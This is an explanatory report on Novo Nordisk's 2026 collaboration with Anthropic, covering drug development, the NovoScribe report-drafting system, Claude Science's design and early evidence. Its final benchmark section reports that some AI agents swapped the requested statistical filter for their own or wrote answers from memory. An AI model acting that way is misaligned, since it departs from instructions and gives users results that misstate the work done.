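# Novo Nordisk and Anthropic's collaboration on AI drug research

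## What the two companies announced, and how a drug is developed

On 16 September 2026, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the American AI company Anthropic announced a collaboration on drug research. Novo Nordisk, which now calls itself Novo, makes the diabetes medicine Ozempic and the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that can read and write text, write computer code and operate other software. Novo will use Claude and Claude Science, an Anthropic application for scientists, to help it search for new medicines and develop software.

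Nearly everything public about the agreement comes from one short press release, Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), which describes what the companies intend to do. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published results from the collaboration.

Novo Nordisk was founded in 1923 and built its business on insulin. It has since expanded into obesity and rare blood and hormone disorders, with newer work on heart disease, kidney disease and Alzheimer's, according to the World Health Summit's company profile, *Novo Nordisk*. It employs more than 67,000 people. In the third quarter of 2026, it had adjusted sales of 79.2 billion Danish kroner and an adjusted operating profit of 31.72 billion kroner (about 4.24 billion euros), according to Trend's *Starke Wegovy-Nachfrage beschert Novo Nordisk Gewinnsprung* (2026).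 Despite these earnings, it has lost market share in the class of drugs that made it rich.

Anthropic is much younger. Former OpenAI staff, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021. It sells access to what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Biology has become one of its lines of business. In February 2026 Anthropic announced research partnerships with two American research organisations, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute, to build AI agents for laboratory science. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as databases and code. Novo was already a customer before September 2026 and had used Claude to help write up its clinical trials.

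Mike Doustdar, Novo's chief executive, gave two reasons for the new agreement. He said AI could raise productivity in research and development (R&D) and "compress the path from research to marketed product". He also expects AI tools to help scientists reason about human biology and how drugs work, and to open completely new scientific opportunities. He repeated Novo's ambition to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company". *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) places this phrase alongside other superlatives that drugmakers have recently attached to their AI projects.

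Amodei said that as AI grows more capable, it could fit a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into ten. He said that leading researchers with access to safe and capable models could shorten research timelines and discover medicines that improve people's lives, and he presented the work with Novo as a way to do this.

Both men are talking about the process of turning an idea in a laboratory into a medicine in a pharmacy. The steps differ greatly in what they require and how long they take, so it matters which steps the agreement covers.

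### From a target to an approved medicine

Development starts with a drug target, which is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug has to act on. Semaglutide, the active substance in both Ozempic and Wegovy, targets the GLP-1 receptor, a protein on the surface of certain cells in the pancreas, the brain and elsewhere. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which switches this receptor on. The pancreas then releases more insulin, and appetite falls. A drug that switches on the same receptor can therefore lower both blood sugar and weight.

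Researchers choose a drug's target based on their best guess about what causes a disease. They look for people whose genes give them unusually high or low levels of a protein and check whether those people get the disease more or less often. They also compare healthy tissue with diseased tissue and switch genes off in mice. All of this evidence can mislead. For example, a protein may be plentiful in sick people only because the illness raises its level, in which case a drug that blocks the protein won't treat the illness.

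Once they have a target, chemists and biologists need a compound that acts on it. They may test thousands of existing compounds for any that bind to the target, or start from something the body already makes. The first version is rarely usable, so the team makes variants, tests them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. This often takes years. They want a compound that binds strongly to the target and weakly to everything else, survives in the body long enough to work, and is practical to make in bulk.

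Semaglutide shows what this involves. Natural GLP-1 lasts about two minutes in the bloodstream before enzymes break it down, so it is nearly useless as a medicine. Novo's chemists changed one of its building blocks so that the main enzyme responsible has trouble cutting it. They also attached a fatty chain that binds to albumin, a common blood protein, which keeps the drug in circulation. The resulting drug lasts about a week, so patients can inject it once a week. A drug candidate is a compound that a company picks for development at the end of such a search, but that no regulator has yet approved.

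Preclinical research, in the broad sense, is all the work in computers, cells and animals before anyone gives the drug to a person, including the steps above. The final part is mostly safety testing. Toxicologists give the candidate to animals, normally a rodent species and a non-rodent one, at doses well above those planned for people, to look for organ damage and work out a cautious first human dose. Animals are an imperfect guide to human safety. Semaglutide causes thyroid tumours in rats and mice, and years after approval nobody has settled whether that matters for people, so the American label still carries a warning. When the preclinical file is complete, the company asks a regulator for permission to start human trials.

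These trials come in three phases:

- Phase 1 tests mainly safety. Typically a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take rising doses while doctors watch for side effects and measure how quickly the body absorbs and clears the drug.
- Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit. Up to a few hundred patients with the disease take part, and the company tries to find the dose that works best.
- Phase 3 measures benefit and harm in large groups. Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the candidate or a comparison, usually a placebo or an existing treatment, and chance decides who gets which. In one Phase 3 trial of semaglutide for obesity, 1,961 adults took part for 68 weeks. Those on the drug lost 14.9% of their weight on average, against 2.4% on placebo.

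For each trial, the company writes a clinical study report, often hundreds of pages long, that gives regulators the methods and results. It then sends these reports, with the preclinical and manufacturing data, to the regulator in each market, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States. A standard American review takes about ten months. Regulators approve a drug only for a stated use. Ozempic won American approval for diabetes in 2017, but Wegovy, which contains the same substance, needed its own trials and won approval for weight management in 2021.

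Most candidates never get that far. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American trade group BIO and its research partners, gives the share of drug programmes that passed each step. About 52% moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, only 29% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58% from Phase 3 to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of applications. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%, or one approval for every thirteen candidates that enter human trials. This excludes projects that ended earlier, in the laboratory.

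The low figure for Phase 2 is significant because that is usually where a company first learns whether the drug helps patients. Duxin Sun and colleagues, in *Why 90% of Clinical Drug Development Fails and How to Improve It?* (2022), attributed 40 to 50% of clinical failures to a lack of benefit and about 30% to side effects that doctors could not manage. The rest failed because the compounds had poor properties as drugs, or because commercial prospects or planning were weak. A drug may fail to help because its target does not drive the disease in humans, because the mouse version of the illness resembles the human one only superficially, or because the dose that would work is more than patients can tolerate.

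Novo had a costly failure of its own in November 2025, when semaglutide did not slow early Alzheimer's disease any more than placebo did in two Phase 3 trials with a total of 3,808 participants. Semaglutide was by then one of the most thoroughly studied drugs in the world, with a well-known safety record, and there were reasonable grounds to think it might protect the brain. Better chemistry or better-run trials would not have changed the result, but better knowledge of the biology might have kept Novo from running the trials.

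A successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from Phase 1 to approval, according to BIO, and the laboratory work before Phase 1 adds several more. Some of that time goes to finding information and organising work, such as reading the literature, recruiting hospitals, cleaning data and writing reports. The rest is biological latency, the time that experiments in cells, animals and people take to run. For example, a trial that measures a drug's effect on body weight over 68 weeks can't finish sooner.

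### The three commitments

Novo made three commitments in the announcement, and they fall at different places on this path.

The broadest commitment is joint work on drug discovery. Novo Nordisk's scientists and computational teams will choose the problems, and the two companies will then develop what Novo Nordisk called "targeted solutions for specific scientific challenges and workflows to support biological reasoning". A workflow is a fixed sequence of research steps, such as the steps for ranking possible drug targets. This work falls mainly at the start of the process, between choosing a target and choosing a candidate. The companies also said they want to speed up development as well as discovery, so the work could extend to later stages.

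They gave no example of such a problem, but Novo's existing research suggests what one might look like. Novo Nordisk's *Innovation and therapeutic focus* describes its scientists' work on medicines that act on several targets at once to treat weight, blood sugar and heart risk together. To design such a medicine, researchers have to work out how the targets affect one another, and the evidence is scattered across thousands of papers and many in-house experiments. An AI model that could assemble this evidence and propose which pair of targets to test next would be doing roughly what the announcement describes, though Novo's staff would still have to run the test.

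If the work stays centred on discovery, it will differ from most of the industry's use of AI. *Novo to partner with Anthropic on drug discovery efforts* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Novo's rivals Lilly, Merck and Roche have all invested in AI, but that drugmakers have used it largely for office productivity and clinical trial design, and less for finding new drugs.

Novo also committed, more narrowly, to an initial test of Claude Science, an application in which Claude agents search scientific databases, run analyses and record how they made each result. Novo will try it on "specific workflows in R&D", starting where the companies expect the greatest impact. It called this a "test" and did not promise to adopt the application across the company.

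This test is harder to place on the path, because "R&D" can cover more or fewer stages. Anthropic's guide for life-sciences companies lists R&D separately from clinical development and regulatory affairs, which would confine the test to laboratory research. But Novo Nordisk merged its research and development functions, according to its annual report for 2025, and its employees may well use "R&D" to mean everything up to the Phase 3 trials. The workflows could therefore be anything from ranking targets to checking a trial's analysis plan. A tool that ranks targets better might eventually change how many candidates fail, whereas one that checks analysis plans would save some weeks on candidates that Novo has already chosen.

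Under the remaining commitment, Novo will use Anthropic's frontier models for what it calls agentic software engineering, in which AI agents write, run and correct code while human engineers direct and review them. A drugmaker needs software at every stage of development, to collect readings from laboratory instruments, put trial data into a form that statisticians can use, and run factories. It also needs software for work unrelated to medicines. Novo described the software work as a "key enabler" for spreading AI through the company. Novo can probably see an effect sooner from this commitment than from the others, since a team can tell within days whether a program works, though the effect on medicines would be indirect.

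Five days after the announcement, Novo held an investor day in London. Novo Nordisk's *Highlights to be presented at Novo’s Capital Markets Day 2026* (2026) lists the company's goals for 2030, which include launching more than five "multi-blockbusters", products that each sell for several billion dollars a year. Since the average drug takes ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, almost anything Novo launches by 2030 must already have been in human trials when the company signed with Anthropic. Claude could help with the analysis and paperwork for those drugs, but it could not have helped to discover them. At the usual pace, a medicine that starts from a biological target chosen in 2027 would reach patients around 2040.

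### What the companies did not disclose

The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to judge the size of the agreement or, later, its success. The companies have not made public:

- What Novo pays. Jensen reported that Novo gave no financial details. Without them nobody outside can tell whether this is a large research programme, with Anthropic's scientists working alongside Novo's, or something closer to a software subscription with extra support.
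- How long the agreement runs, and whether it has milestones at which either side can stop.
- Which diseases and which workflows it covers. Novo narrowed its strategy to obesity and diabetes in 2025. At the London investor day Doustdar said it was time to widen the business again, with liver and heart disease among the candidates, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dansk legemiddelkjempe vil utvide*. The joint work could fall in the old areas or the new ones.
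- How the companies will measure success. Hours saved on a workflow are easy to count, but they say little about whether Novo ends up with better candidates. Better candidates would show up as fewer failures in Phase 2, and that takes years and a good number of drugs to establish. A fair test of Claude Science would also need a record of how long the same workflow took, and how often it went wrong, before the tool arrived.
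- Who owns the results. If Claude proposes a target or a change to a molecule and it proves valuable, Novo will presumably want the patent. The "targeted solutions" are a separate matter, since Anthropic could have good use for them with other customers.
- Whether the agreement is exclusive. On Novo's side it plainly is not exclusive in any general sense. Doustdar himself referred to the company's other technology partners, and EMARKETER's *Novo Nordisk adds another AI drug discovery partner with AWS tie-up* lists arrangements with OpenAI and Nvidia as well as Amazon Web Services. Whether Anthropic may do the same work for Novo's competitors is an open question.

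Novo wrote that the collaboration has "robust data governance and human oversight", but it did not explain which data Claude will have access to or which decisions need a person's approval.

Doustdar has continued to emphasize speed since September. On 17 November he told Danish private investors that Novo should become the world's fastest company at developing new medicines, and that it was already running much faster than when he had spoken to them a year earlier (Sturm, 2026, *Mike Doustdar vil gøre Novo til verdens hurtigste*). The agreement with Anthropic was then two months old, so little of that increase in speed can have come from it.

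## Novo's earlier use of Claude for trial reports and software

Novo's best-documented use of Claude before the 2026 agreement was in NovoScribe, a system the company built to draft clinical study reports near the end of drug development, after trials have finished. Novo and its suppliers have said that it cut a job of several months to ten minutes. That figure covers only the time the software takes to produce a draft. People at Novo still have to check and approve the draft, and the company has not published how long that takes.

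A clinical study report at Novo can run to 300 pages. Statisticians analyse the trial data and produce tables and figures. Medical writers then put the results into a template and describe them, and other staff check that the numbers match their sources. Much of the writing is repetitive because two trials in the same disease need nearly the same description of the disease, and often of the methods.

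### How NovoScribe drafts a report

Louise Lind Skov's content digitalisation team at Novo began the project in mid-2023, according to *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes* by MongoDB, which sells the database that NovoScribe runs on.

The system relies on retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on a task and gives them to a language model along with the request. The model can then write from those passages and depends less on what it absorbed in training. In NovoScribe the process goes roughly like this:

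1. Novo stores passages from report templates and earlier approved text in the database, with a note of where each passage came from, who wrote it and when. Alongside each passage sits an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. Statisticians supply the tables and figures from the new trial. The software compares embeddings to find the stored passages that best fit those results.
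3. A language model, such as Claude, receives the passages and the results and helps to draft the report section by section.
4. Writers check the draft against its sources, which NovoScribe lists for them, and Novo's reviewers then correct and approve it.

People are also involved earlier, when the team builds its database of approved text. Tobias Kröpelin, NovoScribe's technical lead, said in a second MongoDB customer story that a person picks the best of five possible versions of a passage, and that version goes into the database. Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants* (2025), a summary of an earlier press report, says that Claude could reuse its clinical definition of obesity in every later report on an obesity trial once an expert had approved it.

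This design leaves the model less room to invent things, because a person has already approved much of the wording. The software could still retrieve a passage that suited an earlier trial but misdescribes the new one, or the model could put the wrong number into an otherwise correct sentence.

At first the team also used models other than Claude, switching between Claude 3, Amazon's Titan and a private version of ChatGPT depending on the report. Skov said that early models made so many mistakes that correcting them sometimes took longer than writing from scratch. Her colleague Waheed Jowiya saw errors fall significantly when Novo tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the database and the approved text. Jowiya credits Claude with cutting writing time by 90% in Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates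 clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, while Kröpelin credits MongoDB with the same reduction in MongoDB's account.

### What the ten minutes replaced

Novo's suppliers disagree about how long a report took before NovoScribe. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the system, has published a different figure from the other two companies.

| Account | Before NovoScribe | With NovoScribe |
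|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes |
| MongoDB, *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes* | Around 12 weeks | 10 minutes |
| MongoDB, second customer story | Up to 19 weeks | 90% less writing time |
| AWS | Up to 15 weeks, with 40 to 50 people | Minutes, with three people |

These baselines may all be accurate, but for different measures. The 19 weeks is a maximum for the full cycle of writing, reviews, rewrites and approvals. Skov gave 12 weeks as the usual time to "compile" a report, which may leave out the last rounds of approval. AWS's 15 weeks is also a maximum, for "generating" reports. Anthropic's figure is for "clinical study documentation", so it could be a rougher version of the 12 weeks or an average that includes other documents.

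Anthropic and MongoDB also say that one writer used to complete about 2.3 reports a year. At about 45 working weeks a year, that is nearly 20 weeks per report, which fits the longest baseline best. This suggests that the full job, including approval, took well over the 10 or 12 weeks in the headlines.

These baselines aren't fair comparisons with the ten minutes, which doesn't include the work people do. The 90% figure is more informative, and would reduce 12 weeks to about six working days. Kröpelin said the saving could be much larger if people didn't have to review each report, but that "we can't have a machine owning the document". Anthropic also reports that Novo has cut its review cycles in half, but doesn't give their length before or after.

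The American drugmaker Merck has been clearer about this. Merck (2025) said in a press release that its own report-writing system can produce a draft in as little as five minutes, but that a first draft fully reviewed by people takes 80 hours, down 56% from 180. Nearly all of the remaining time is human work. Novo may do better than Merck because it has a larger stock of approved text, or it may count fewer of the hours. Novo's published figures don't show which.

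AWS describes a team of 40 to 50 people working for up to 15 weeks, which reads as if one report needed all of them. If they had worked on it full time, a single report would have taken about 15 years of labour, which is inconsistent with a writer finishing 2.3 reports a year. MongoDB says, more plausibly, that Novo can handle its whole writing workload for these reports with three full-time staff where it once needed 42. At the old rate, 42 writers would produce about 97 reports a year, so three people would have to produce about 32 each, or one every week and a half. That is quick but believable for someone who checks and corrects drafts, especially if scientists and statisticians elsewhere in the company do part of the reviewing.

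Jowiya has said that getting a medicine to market a day sooner can add around $15 million in revenue. That is about $5.5 billion a year, so he is describing a very successful drug. Finishing a report sooner also gets a drug to market sooner only if the company was waiting for that report to apply for approval, and saving a few weeks is a small change to a process that takes more than ten years. Anthropic writes that medicines are already reaching patients faster, but it does not name any.

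### Errors and quality

Novo says the new reports contain fewer errors and have drawn very positive feedback from regulators. It hasn't published an error count or named a regulator. Regulators would see the reports after Novo's staff had corrected them, so their feedback is evidence about the whole process, not about Claude's drafts.

Outsiders can't easily check the full reports. For studies completed after 31 May 2023, the public can download only a synopsis and a summary for lay readers, according to Novo Nordisk's *Information and results are shared*. Anyone who wants the full report has to request it, and a board evaluates the request. The project began in mid-2023, so this restriction probably covers most of the reports NovoScribe has drafted.

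The most detailed evidence on drafts of this kind comes from another drugmaker, Takeda, and concerns a different type of document. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool called AutoIND on two of Takeda's past applications to begin human trials. AutoIND summarised the laboratory and animal studies behind each application. For the first, it processed 18,870 pages and produced a draft in 3.7 hours, about 96% less than the roughly 100 hours Takeda's writers estimated they would have needed.

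An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts at 70% and 78% of the maximum. Most of the facts were right, but the drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's and still left out important information. About a third of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. In some places the tool gave the wrong number, such as 11 hours for an effect that began after 7, or reported that a larger dose had a larger effect when the study showed no such pattern. It also always omitted a required test of the drug preparations given to the animals.

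Eser and colleagues still reported no critical errors. This is hard to accept, because they had defined a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the application, and had listed the omission of that same test as an example. They also didn't measure how long an expert would need to fix the drafts. One person did all the scoring, and the team came from Takeda and from Weave, the company that sells the tool. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the study shows that experts can still have a lot of work to do after a tool cuts the time for a first draft by 97%.

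Resaro, a third-party testing company, has tested Merck's tool, though not in much depth. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes how Resaro looked for invented or contradictory statements in one report from one trial. Resaro couldn't get the original trial documents, so it reconstructed them from the finished report. Anything missing from the report would also be missing from the reconstruction, which makes omissions very hard to detect. Resaro did not publish an error rate.

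Randomised evidence exists only for much shorter documents. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished the summaries about a minute sooner on average than those who started from nothing, a difference that could be due to chance, and they took longer over the referrals. A 300-page report requires far more typing, so Novo's gain is surely larger, though checking the draft takes time too.

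### Jobs

Novo still employs many medical writers, who also prepare trial protocols, consent forms and answers to regulators' questions, so the drop from 42 writers to three does not mean that it dismissed 39 people. *Medical Writer/Senior Medical Writer (12- months Maternity Covers)*, a Novo job advert that closed in December 2025, gives their number as around 160 worldwide. *Experienced Medical Writer (one-year temporary position)*, which closed in May 2026, gives "200+". Other Novo adverts from 2025 and 2026 give one of these two numbers, with no clear trend.

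In early 2025 Novo said it had no plans to cut writers but would hire fewer, according to Wallstreetcn. That September it announced 9,000 job cuts, mainly in staff functions such as IT. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, lists the company's reason as simplifying the organisation and does not mention AI.

Some of the lost work may have been outside Novo. Patient guides for new trials used to involve months of exchanges with external agencies, and Anthropic reports that Novo can now produce one in under a minute. In *The worldwide landscape of freelance medical writing*, Rocha et al. (2024) informally surveyed freelance medical writers about their workload. Some had noticed no change, while one said that work "just doesn't seem to be there anymore". The survey did not establish a cause.

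### Claude Code and the 11-person team

The software part of the 2026 agreement also has a precedent at Novo. The 11-person NovoScribe team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which takes instructions in ordinary language.

Jowiya has a doctorate in molecular biology and little programming experience. He used to have to turn his feature ideas into technical specifications and pass them to the developers. With Claude Code he could build a rough working version himself and show it to them. Anthropic says this takes hours instead of days or weeks, and that it let the team do more without growing. This would help because the person who knows what a trial report needs can try out an idea, and drop it if it doesn't work, before anyone works on it for a week.

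Anthropic also says that Novo used Claude Code to develop NovoScribe. That can only be true of later versions, because Claude Code was first released in February 2025 and, according to MongoDB, NovoScribe was already compiling about 30% of Novo's trial reports in 2024.

A prototype also needs much more work before a drugmaker can rely on it. The team extended NovoScribe to patient booklets quickly, but device verification protocols, which set out how to test products such as injection pens, took several months because the team had to connect older systems and bring in their disorganised data. Anthropic reports that these protocols now take 95% fewer resources to write. It gives no figures on bugs, security or maintenance, which will matter more once AI agents write code for the whole company.

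### Why drug discovery is harder

Language models are unusually well suited to writing trial reports because the results already exist, approved examples show what good text looks like, and a reviewer can check a sentence against a table in minutes. Software prototypes are also easy to check, since a user can run one and see whether it works.

A scientist who asks Claude for a new drug target has none of this help. No table contains the right answer, and only experiments and trials can show whether a convincing suggestion is wrong. NovoScribe is also used only after a trial has ended, so a faster report can't change whether the drug helped the patients.

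Novo's use of Claude that comes closest to drug discovery is finding information in the company's own records. Jowiya said that Claude had solved one of his team's biggest problems, extracting data from old research documents, and Novo was considering it for deeper analysis of trial data. Scientists choosing a drug target could use Claude in the same way to find a forgotten experiment before they repeat it. Anthropic has not reported a case at Novo where this led to a new target or drug candidate.

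## Claude Science, the tool Novo is testing

Claude Science runs on a scientist's own computer. Anthropic released it in beta on 30 June 2026, eleven weeks before the agreement with Novo. It first ran on macOS and Linux, and Anthropic has since added Windows. Paid Claude plans include it, so a company that already has a plan can start testing once its administrator enables the application.

It contains no new AI model and uses the same Claude models as Anthropic's other products.

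### How it handles a request

A scientist types a request in ordinary language. A coordinating agent works out the steps, and for a long job it may propose a plan for the scientist to approve. It can then split the job among specialist agents that work in parallel, for example one on genetics and another on protein structure. These agents have more than 60 skills and connectors, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). A connector links Claude to an outside database or tool, such as ChEMBL, which holds measurements of how compounds act on their targets. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a task, and a laboratory can save its own methods as skills for later sessions.

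The agents write code and run it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where programs can reach only certain files and websites. Claude must ask permission before opening a new folder, contacting a new website or starting a job on another machine. Some analyses, such as predicting the shapes of thousands of proteins, need more computing power than a laptop has. Claude can send these to the laboratory's computing cluster or to rented machines and collect the results.

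Each figure or table comes with the code that produced it, details of the software environment, a plain description and the whole conversation. Months later, a colleague can find out why a target ranked second and run the same code again. This makes the work easier to check, although rerunning the code will also repeat any mistakes in it.

A reviewer agent checks the output for incorrect citations, numbers it can't trace to any step, and figures that don't match their code. Users can add their own criteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science* user guide, the reviewer compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran, but doesn't rerun the analysis.

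At the launch event, Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial team for healthcare and life sciences, said that Claude could "run the work" and not just help with it, MedCity News reported. Anthropic is more cautious in the user guide, where it tells scientists to verify results before relying on them in research or later decisions.

### What leaves the laboratory

The laboratory's files stay on its own computers, but the Claude models run on Anthropic's service, so anything Claude reads must go there. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, each request carries the conversation so far, including the scientist's prompts, the contents of files Claude has read, the code and its output, and database results.

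How much this reveals depends on the task. Suppose Novo has a file on gene activity in a million cells. Claude can write code that runs on Novo's server, averages the activity for each type of cell and prints a table of 30 rows. Anthropic then receives the code and the table but not the data for individual cells. If Claude opens a confidential PDF about an unannounced compound, Anthropic receives its text. In drug discovery, small pieces of information may be the most sensitive, because a rival would learn more about Novo's plans from a list of ten targets than from most raw data.

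Information can also move between projects on the same computer because, according to Anthropic's *Core concepts*, Claude's code can read the saved results of all of a user's projects. A scientist working on two programmes that Novo wants to keep apart, perhaps because one involves an outside partner, could mix their information by accident.

### The biology models it can call

Claude can explain what a receptor does and write code to analyse data, but as a language model trained mainly on text, it is poorly suited to calculating where each atom in a protein sits. For that kind of work, Claude Science can call on specialised models through software from the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic names three of them:

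- Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from many forms of life. It resembles a language model in that it learned by predicting the next letter. It can estimate how unusual a mutation is, which helps to judge whether the mutation damages a gene.
- OpenFold3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, alone or together with DNA, RNA or small molecules. It is an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind.
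- Boltz-2, from researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion, also predicts shapes. In addition, it estimates how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein.

None of these models can read a paper or take a request in ordinary language. OpenFold3, for instance, takes the sequence of a protein and returns coordinates for its atoms, with an estimate of how reliable they are. Claude chooses the model, prepares the input and interprets the output, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps. If Claude gives OpenFold3 two proteins that never meet in the body, the model will still return a shape for the pair, and Claude has to recognise that the shape is meaningless.

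### A worked example: ranking obesity targets

The project in this example is invented as an illustration and is not a known Novo project, but the genes and drugs are real.

A scientist asks Claude Science to rank 20 genes as targets for a new obesity drug. The list includes GPR75, which carries the instructions for a receptor in the brain, CNR1 (the CB1 cannabinoid receptor), GIPR (the receptor for the gut hormone GIP) and FTO, a gene well known for its link to body weight. The work could go like this:

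1. The coordinating agent proposes three parallel searches and a formula for combining their results. The scientist approves the plan and gives Claude access to a folder of in-house data.
2. A genetics agent looks for people with unusual versions of each gene and compares their weight with everyone else's. It finds strong evidence for GPR75. In 2021 a team led by the American drugmaker Regeneron reported that people with one broken copy had less than half the usual odds of obesity.
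3. An expression agent checks which tissues each gene is active in. Genes that are active in the parts of the brain that control appetite gain points. Genes that are active in many other organs lose points, because a drug might cause side effects there.
4. A safety agent looks for past drugs against each target. For CNR1 it finds rimonabant, which blocked the CB1 receptor. Patients lost weight, but some became depressed or suicidal, and European regulators suspended the drug in 2008. CNR1 drops down the list.
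5. The coordinating agent turns the evidence into scores and writes a report with GPR75 in first place. The reviewer agent checks the report.

The reviewer can catch errors that leave a mismatch in the record. For example, if the report gives the reduction in the odds of obesity as 74% but the paper Claude retrieved gives 54%, the reviewer can flag the difference. It can also flag a chart Claude drew from an earlier version of the table, or a citation to a paper about another gene.

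It is much less likely to catch a wrong inference from correct data. Common variants inside the FTO gene have an unusually strong link with obesity, and many researchers first assumed that FTO was responsible. Later experiments showed that the variants act at least partly by changing the activity of two nearby genes, IRX3 and IRX5. If Claude assigned each variant to the gene it sits in, FTO would get a high score, and every number behind that score would match the database. An obesity researcher would notice the mistake because the FTO case is well known, but the same mistake with an obscure gene could easily pass. Novo could add a review criterion requiring evidence that a variant affects the gene it is assigned to, but this would help only with the kinds of mistake its scientists had thought of.

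The formula is another weak point. A gene that ranks first when genetics counts for half the score and safety for a quarter may lose its place if the scientist swaps those weights. The reviewer can confirm that Claude applied the formula correctly, but not that the formula was a good one.

Other mistakes would show up only in experiments. People with weakened versions of GIPR tend to be thinner, which suggests a drug should block the receptor. But Lilly's tirzepatide activates it, along with the GLP-1 receptor, and is one of the most effective weight-loss drugs on sale. Amgen's experimental drug MariTide blocks the GIP receptor while activating the GLP-1 receptor, and patients in its trials also lost a lot of weight. It would have been very hard to predict from the genetic data that both approaches could work.

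GPR75 raises a similar uncertainty. People with a broken copy of the gene have had it since conception, so a drug that blocks the receptor in a 50-year-old might do much less. To find out, Novo would have to make such a drug and test it in cells, animals and eventually people.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, said at the launch that AI had largely not solved the problem of telling whether a drug target is the right one to pursue, according to MedCity News. He also sits on Anthropic's board and has good reason to praise the product, so the admission carries some weight.

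### What early users report

Manifold Bio, which designs medicines to target specific organs, has used Claude Science for a task similar to this example. For each tissue and possible target, Claude assessed whether the protein appears on the surface of cells, how it moves, and how safe it would be to target. It then ranked the targets by criteria that Manifold had learned from its own data. Manifold used the ranking to choose targets for its latest experiments, and said that a general coding assistant could not have done this from start to finish.

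Anthropic has not reported how many of the chosen targets worked, or whether Manifold's scientists would have picked different ones. A bad choice also matters less to Manifold than to Novo. Manifold tests millions of molecules against hundreds of targets at once in a living body, so a bad choice wastes only one of those hundreds, while a bad obesity target could set Novo back years.

Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built about 20 skills to write literature reviews with the application. Some agents read thousands of papers and store each one's central claim and main number in a database. Others write the review section by section from the database, and each writer works with a reviewer agent that checks accuracy and citations. A review used to take his team as long as two years. He now has about ten, many over 100 pages long.

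These are drafts, and Lecoq's team is still working with experts to improve the reviewer agents. In an interview in Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, he said that Claude sometimes made mistakes, so the researchers had to check the text carefully, and that it couldn't read papers behind paywalls. He also found that it needed more work at judging the quality of a paper, as opposed to counting how many papers support an idea. This matters a great deal when choosing a drug target, because ten weak mouse studies can agree and still be wrong, and one good human study may be enough to show it.

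Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, studies how thousands of inherited variants combine to affect a person's risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. He said that Claude Science completed comprehensive analyses in roughly a tenth of the usual time. According to Anthropic, his group independently confirmed the results. Neither he nor Anthropic has said how many analyses this covers, or whether the reported time includes checking. His group began this research before Claude Science existed, so it was better placed to notice a strange result than a team new to the disease would be.

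Francis told Mackenzie that when he asks what to do next, Claude very often suggests the three ideas he already had in mind, plus a couple he hadn't thought of. Some of them lead nowhere. Claude also refused some of his team's requests about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its biosecurity rules.

Anthropic gave both men early access, and the Allen Institute is one of its research partners, so they aren't a random sample of scientists. Mackenzie also interviewed Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, who liked seeing each step and the reason for it but said calculations could take longer because more of them ran on his own computer. All three plan to keep using the tool.

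One customer quoted on Anthropic's *Claude Science* product page says the tool almost immediately found contamination from a laboratory virus in gene-activity data, after the customer's team had struggled with the problem for most of a year. This seems a very suitable use because the team already had the data, and once someone suggests a virus, it is fairly easy to check for its genetic sequence.

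### Tests and benchmarks

No outside group appears to have published a controlled test of Claude Science itself. The best independent evidence is about the Claude models. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 97 data analyses built from published biology studies. Each analysis typically has seven steps, and later steps often depend on earlier ones. Software graded each step from 0 to 1 against the published result.

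Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with an average score of 0.57, and the weakest model averaged 0.43. When the agents learned that an answer was wrong and could make up to three attempts, Opus 5 averaged 0.67. These averages include partial credit. On questions that weren't multiple-choice, where agents couldn't simply guess from a list, they scored at least 0.7 on only 15 to 24% of steps on the first attempt, depending on the model, and on 22 to 34% after up to three attempts.

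Every model also scored lower on steps that built on its own earlier answers. This is a problem for target ranking, where the last step depends on all the others. It suggests that a scientist should check each stage before the next one starts. The application allows this, but checking takes up some of the time the application saves.

The most common failure was returning far too many or too few results. In the obesity example, an agent might pass 200 genes to the next step when only 12 met the scientist's threshold. Other agents replaced the statistical filter in the instructions with their own, or wrote whole answers from memory. Claude Science's reviewer should be able to flag an answer written from memory, because its numbers would not trace to any step. The reviewer could more easily miss a changed filter, because the numbers would still match the code.

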